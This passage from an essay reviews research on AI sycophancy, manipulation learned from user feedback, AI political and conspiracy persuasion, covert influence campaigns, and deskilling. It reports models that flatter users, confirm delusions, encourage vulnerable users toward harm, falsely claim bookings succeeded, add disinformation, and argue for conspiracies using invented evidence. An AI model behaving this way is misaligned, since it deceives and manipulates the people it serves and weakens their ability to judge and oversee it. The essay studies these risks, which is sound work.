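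They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a dispute, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after an answer that disagreed with them, compared with 50 percent after one that flattered them.

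People rated the flattering model's responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. A developer who trained on these ratings would get a model that makes people more stubborn, without anyone intending it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the experiments under the same title. They later added one to test whether it matters who people think is advising them. Participants trusted an answer less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The new experiment also replicated the original result with 801 new people, although the same team ran it with much the same materials.

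The experiments compared a chatbot that affirmed people with one that disapproved of them. They had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them humbler. The dependence in the title refers to people saying, after one conversation, that they intended to return. This does not show whether people come to rely on such advice over months or lose the habit of judging for themselves.

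### How users rate conversations that mislead them

People in an experiment know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked at ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They had an AI system read 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and flag those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own or act against their own values. They call these conversations potentially disempowering.

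Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases. The false belief usually came from the user, who might suspect, for instance, that relatives or the police were watching them. Claude then confirmed it with growing enthusiasm as the user added to it.

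Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was substantially lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

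The evidence from regretful users suggests that people give low ratings when they notice a harm. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know anything has gone wrong, and may well be grateful. Training on ratings would therefore discourage bad advice that backfires quickly and encourage errors that users never discover.

Unlike experiments such as those of Cheng and colleagues, this evidence doesn't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer. People who want someone to agree with them may rate conversations differently from people who want help with a spreadsheet, though Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subjects. Users also chose whether to leave a rating. People sometimes have good reasons to hand a decision to someone else, so a high rating for a conversation where they did so isn't always a mistake.

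### Finding the people it works on

A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, but users reveal a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how a model uses that information, with a second language model playing the users and giving thumbs up or down.

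In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs up for sensible advice. Others, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave one for encouragement to act on the urge. At first, the model gave almost entirely sensible advice. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged the gameable users but still advised everyone else well, even when only 2 percent of users were gameable. A short description of each user helped the model tell the two groups apart, but the result held when the description didn't mention that the user was gullible.

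In a second setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking, a claim they couldn't check.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little difference between the manipulative models and the originals, and no difference when 2 percent of users were gameable. A company could study its chatbot's average behavior and find it excellent, because the other 98 percent of users would be served well.

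The experiment's weak point is that its users were simulated. A language model playing a person who rewards encouragement to take drugs doesn't show how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues answer that even a tiny minority is enough for a model to learn the behavior. That is a fair but limited answer, because real users change their minds, and some come back later to complain. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness in its users, but weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are.

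### Do recommender systems make people predictable?

Social media companies began training recommendation systems on user feedback, such as clicks and viewing time, before chatbot developers did. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that this changes the users. A system that maximizes clicks does best with people whose clicks it can predict, so it learns to make people more predictable. Russell suspected that this pushes users toward political extremes, because extremists' clicks are easier to predict.

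A system has an incentive to change its users only if it gains from what they will be like later. A program that picks each item only to get the next click has no such incentive, but one that plans for clicks over several months does. A company might also end up with a recommender that changes users if it tests whole versions for months and keeps the one with the most clicks, even if no version plans ahead.

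Williams and colleagues cite simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) in which recommender systems learned to shift simulated users' preferences because doing so earned more reward from them later. Williams and colleagues also trained their chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but didn't see a significant increase, which they attributed to unstable training.

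Evidence from real users is less favorable to Russell. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the recommended feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, these users had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other side had not measurably changed. If the recommendations had been reshaping people's politics as well as holding their attention, one might expect some change when they stopped, although three months may be too short to undo years of use.

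That experiment measured attitudes, while Russell's claim is about predictability. A test of his claim would have to distinguish users becoming more predictable from the recommender learning more about them, because both improve its predictions. The incentive he describes can change simulated users, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made real people more predictable.

### Competing for customers and votes

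Sellers who exaggerate may take business from those who don't. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses small simulated markets to test how this pressure affects language models. Two models, instructed to stay truthful, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with an invented personality, chose the messages they preferred, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages.

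Most of the trained models won more often, and most also behaved worse. The social media model built on Alibaba's Qwen won about 57.5 percent of its contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. When El and Zou gave the same training to Meta's Llama, disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, the only exception among the ten combinations of model and harm they examined.

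Percentage increases make some of these changes look bigger than they are. El and Zou report a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. Their abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in election disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. So appeals that worked on simulated customers also worked on real ones. Most of the added appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as better writing, because training added misrepresentation to only about one pitch in 300. In this market, lying was a small by-product of learning to sell, and a rule against it would have lost the sellers few sales.

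An example of the by-product is a pitch for a watch case that praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", when the product description didn't mention silicone. In the social media task, a post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the news story had said at least 78. Readers wouldn't see either error as manipulation, but a model that produces millions of such messages could leave people with many false beliefs that slightly favor the model's owner.

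### Training that reduces the effect

When developers can check whether answers are correct, as Wen and colleagues did, they can reward correct answers instead of approval. This is little help with advice about a marriage or a vote, where developers have no correct answer to check against.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. Developers would also have to apply it selectively, since penalizing all agreement would discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right.

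Williams and colleagues had mixed results with more familiar remedies. When they added examples of safe behavior to the training data, up to three quarters of the total, the therapist model still encouraged vulnerable users but did better on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no remedy. They also had another AI system remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying about bookings and the model learned a less obvious kind of manipulation. It talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

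The evidence on reward models that companies actually use is somewhat more encouraging. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers by its scores did not much change how common such replies were, whereas users' raw ratings would have suggested a clear preference for them. A company can evidently remove some of the bias in user ratings before it reaches the finished model, though this reward model did not go as far as discouraging the behavior.

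After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release on its testers' judgement even if the user figures looked good. This puts people back in charge of a decision that had been based on a measure. It works as long as the testers can tell that something is wrong, as some of them did in April 2025. The programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues failed to do this, and made more mistakes with the trained model's programs than with the original's even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

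## How strong systematized persuasion is

Training a chatbot on ratings can unintentionally teach it to mislead people, but campaigns, companies and governments also try to change minds deliberately. Systematized persuasion is persuasion that someone continuously improves by testing many messages and keeping what works. For example, a campaign could have a language model write a dozen replies to a doubtful voter and have a second model predict which would move the voter most. The campaign would send that reply and use the result to improve the next prediction.

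### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested much of this method on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a language model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with a control group.

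For the selection step, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. The experiments also tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points of persuasion added |
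|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT‑4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Sending the best predicted reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the best predicted reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
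| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Personal information helped surprisingly little, given how much people worry about messages tailored to their weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from conversation either, which conflicts with the table, but Hackenburg's larger experiment could detect smaller differences.

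The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than instructions to use facts, and some did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Selecting replies is the part of the experiment closest to Christiano's trial and error, and its benefit was modest. Choosing from more replies would increase the benefit only slowly. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the predictions are perfect, choosing from 1,000 replies instead of 12 only doubles the gain. Training the models on the selected replies, which the experiment didn't do, could strengthen the effect, as it does with ratings.

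Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the best of these methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. When they contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT‑4o's original effect remained.

### Voters and candidates

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later.

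The chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them. Voters who talked to a chatbot for the other side moved almost four points in one direction and 2.3 in the other, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that they rarely changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections, a chatbot for a less favored candidate moved opinions by roughly 10 points.

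Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is suggestive, but these results measure ratings rather than votes, and someone can rate a candidate three points higher and still vote for the opponent.

### Against people paid to persuade

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was any more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference between the two, about two hundredths of a standard deviation. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages rather than conversations, and five of those seven tested GPT‑3 or GPT‑3.5, which were already old. The individual results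 also varied considerably. For these reasons, the average is a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model is in conversation.

Newer experiments found a clear advantage for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had British participants discuss policy by text with either a person or a recent AI model. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

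| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view and what the AI would have written instead. Afterward, they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

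The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so they may have been slower than real campaigners would be.

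This advantage could weaken people's reasoning even though it requires no special insight into human weakness, because someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can check very few of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

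The researchers also measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

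Changes in opinion lasted a little better. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows yet whether the AI's small lasting effect would add up over many conversations, which matters more for a society where people talk to AI every day.

### Does persuasion favor the truth?

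In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made AI models more persuasive often made their claims less accurate, so better persuasion may not leave people better informed. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When the newer GPT‑4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16 percent across all conditions.

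The false claims appear to be a side effect of making so many claims. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one with American voters, told Science News that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so neither lying nor telling the truth gave a persuader an advantage on these political issues.

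Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They had GPT‑4 argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed, using evidence that addressed that person's reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims rated more than 99 percent of them true.

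Conversations with a language model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested such conversations within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief in a conspiracy fell by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a conversation about something else, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used less evidence and more often asked questions and advised people not to jump to conclusions. Effects on people's beliefs about later events were mixed.

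The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT‑4o argue for or against it. They tested three setups of the model.

| Setup | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
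| Standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard model told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model wasn't told to be accurate, it was about as persuasive promoting conspiracies as debunking them. In the first two setups, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it. Telling the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, and often argued against it once it started presenting accurate information.

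Accuracy mattered more here than in the political experiments, probably because of the subject. An honest advocate can find plenty of true claims for either side of a tax debate. But about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so an honest advocate for them had far fewer true claims to use. Truth seems to have an advantage when the evidence strongly favors one side and something forces the persuader to be accurate.

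Developers decide whether a model resists instructions to promote falsehoods. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracies by between 16 and 23 points. GPT‑5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

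Truth had some advantages even without such a rule. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When another conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. But every misled participant received that correction immediately, which would rarely happen outside an experiment.

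### A prosecutor who never lies

A persuader can greatly change decisions without making a false statement. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor must by law report the full results of any investigation, but can choose what to investigate.

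Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 300 | 0 |
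| Innocent | 300 | 400 |

Half of the 600 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, for a conviction rate of 60 percent. The judge understands exactly how the investigation works and reasons perfectly, but still convicts 300 innocent people. The judge decides 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

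The prosecutor's influence is limited because evidence can't raise the judge's estimate of guilt on average. If the estimate rises for some defendants, it must fall for others, so that the average stays at 30 percent. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, and *t* is at least 0.3, the highest possible conviction rate is 0.3 / *t*. A judge who required 90 percent certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

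A chatbot that argues from true claims can similarly choose what its listener learns. When GPT‑4o was required to be accurate, it still raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points, although only about 6 percent of its claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues found that it could emphasize suggestive facts and leave out context. Fact-checkers would have trouble with such a conversation because they check claims one at a time. The chatbot's listeners are also in a weaker position than the judge, because they don't know how it chose what to tell them.

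An opponent can undo the prosecutor's work. Suppose the defense can order another test of the 600 incriminated defendants, and chooses one that proves 10 of them guilty and reveals nothing else. Of the other 590, 290 are guilty, which is just under half, so the judge acquits all 590. A prosecutor who expects this can do no better than a perfect investigation, which brings the conviction rate back to 30 percent. Competition between persuaders can reveal the truth, but this example assumes that both sides can investigate and that the judge listens to both.

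### From a conversation to an electorate

Outside experiments, most people don't spend nine minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. The average effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters reached, times the effect on each of them, times the fraction of that effect that lasts. If a campaign's chatbot reaches 2 percent of voters and moves them by 10 points, and 40 percent of the effect remains on election day, the average shift is 0.08 points. An assistant that half of voters already use would produce an average shift of 0.2 points even if it moved each of them by only one point, assuming the same fraction lasted.

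Reach can therefore matter more than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make the same point, noting that pieces of digital content differ far more in audience size than in persuasiveness. Popular assistants reach many people and may influence them without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

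Competing messages should weaken the effect further. In most of these experiments, participants heard only one side, whereas a voter also hears from the other side, friends and the news. If two campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, much of their influence may cancel out. That won't happen if only one campaign has chatbots, or if one company supplies both and decides which positions its models will argue for.

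People also resist sources they distrust, but just knowing they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them much. The American voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still influenced them. More specific suspicions help. For example, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect by about 48 percent across two experiments with 3,208 people.

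A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, but the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. People who felt they had learned more also tended to change their opinions more, but this feeling had little to do with whether they signed. A campaign that wants action would have to measure action, and might choose different messages than if it measured opinions.

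### Covert campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two foreign influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT. Russian operators ran a supposed research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

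AI produced only some of the persuasive material. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI usually did not see them creating campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

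NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's analysis, stories the campaigns placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. This supports the view that reach is the main obstacle, since producing more posts with AI doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

None of this shows whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports, and they had reason to impress their superiors. Wide circulation is also an imperfect measure of influence, because people may read a story without believing it. OpenAI can see only what its own users do, so the two cases don't show how common such campaigns are or how well the undetected ones work.

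### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI openly and on a large scale in 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). By mid-October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

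These figures show that campaigns adopted the technology quickly, often without telling viewers, but not that the ads worked. Campaigns spent the $187 million to run the ads, and might otherwise have spent much of it on conventional ones. Because nearly all the ads came from the Republican side, comparing results where they ran with results elsewhere would mix their effect with everything else that helped or hurt Republicans. Researchers could isolate the effect by showing AI-made and conventional versions of the same ad to randomly chosen voters.

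An ad also can't answer a viewer's objections or supply dozens of claims, which were AI's main advantages in the experiments. AI may help campaigns more by making ads cheaper to produce, which would let a campaign test hundreds of versions and run the best. The spending totals don't show how many campaigns did this.

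## Whether human reasoning falls behind

Persuasion does more damage when people can't reason well enough to evaluate it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano predicts that human reasoning will become weaker compared to machine reasoning, a prediction that could mean several things.

People might reason worse than they used to, as when a navigator who has long relied on satellite positioning can no longer read a chart. They might reason as well as ever but too slowly, as when a city council needs a month to understand a budget that automated departments revise every hour. Or their reasoning might stop affecting decisions, as when a minister's sensible orders no longer have their intended effect.

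Christiano's 2019 story ends with human reasoning no longer affecting decisions because machines have outpaced people. This doesn't require people to reason worse than before, even if the story is read as one about manipulation. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reasons perfectly and still convicts 300 innocent people. A real decline in reasoning would make the failure harder to repair, though, because people need their own judgement to notice that AI systems have gone wrong.

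People can be outpaced and still keep control. Most patients know far less medicine than their doctors but still decide for themselves whether to have an operation. They can ask a second doctor, and they usually find out whether the treatment worked. Much therefore depends on whether people can still tell good advice from bad.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at their work comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics used the system on some days and not on others, so the researchers could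 compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The clinics had no comparison group that never used AI, so something else might have changed over those months. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop in detection, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these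 are too rare for the comparison to be very reliable.

The loss was smaller than AI's usual benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, compared with the 6.0 points the Polish doctors lost when working without it. A patient whose doctor was using AI was probably still better off. The loss would matter most when the system was off, broken or wrong.

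*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study that looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In the Norwegian one, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

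| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The corresponding estimate in Poland was a 31 percent fall. A loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

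Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't raise their detection rate even when it was on.

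The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill. It didn't count the smallest polyps, which are the ones AI is best at finding. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could hide a decline.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found no decline in their performance when they examined patients without it. Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors might have improved over three years anyway. Together, the three studies suggest that experienced people can lose some sharpness while they depend on AI, but they don't show that the loss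 is common or permanent.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The colonoscopy doctors had learned their skill before AI arrived, but someone who has AI from the beginning may never learn the skill at all. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. One group could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT‑4, a second could use a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and a third had only their books and notes.

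The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without any chatbot. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised without one.

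Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a programming library none of them knew, and gave half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the half with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other half 67 percent. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Those who used it to understand the library tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been more interested in learning.

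People may not notice when AI isn't helping. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. Developers may still misjudge their own speed, though, since better tools don't make people better at timing themselves.

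These trials lasted from an hour to a few months, and each tested one skill. Societies have let many skills lapse without much harm, such as navigating by the stars. Lost skills would matter to the 2019 story if people needed them to check what AI systems are doing. A programmer who never learns a library can't easily tell whether the AI's code uses it correctly. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

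### Following wrong advice

People can also have the necessary skill and fail to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed nine studies of doctors and AI, several of which tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Doctors who read mammograms became much less accurate when the AI suggested a wrong answer or missed a cancer. In another trial, a language model's errors misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

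A system can also perform badly in ordinary use without the people who rely on it noticing. Sánchez describes a program that warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently on pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

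Sánchez calls this evidence a signal rather than a demonstration, because it comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits. The studies also measured what doctors did when the advice was wrong. If the advice is usually right, a doctor who always follows it could make fewer mistakes overall than one who relies only on her own judgment. But she and everyone else who followed it would make the same mistakes as the machine.

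### How advice could become control

The safety of an AI that can only give advice depends on people being able to ignore it. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that this safeguard can weaken as people get used to the advice. In one example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the driver has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

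Oberman turns this into a mathematical model. He writes ε for the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each message, reliance changes to

(1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades on its own. The factor 1 − ε means reliance has less room to grow as it increases.

The adviser earns approval in every round and tries to earn as much as possible over time. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful but more flattering or engaging one, which builds reliance but immediately lowers approval by c. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so reliance adds α × ε to approval in every later round.

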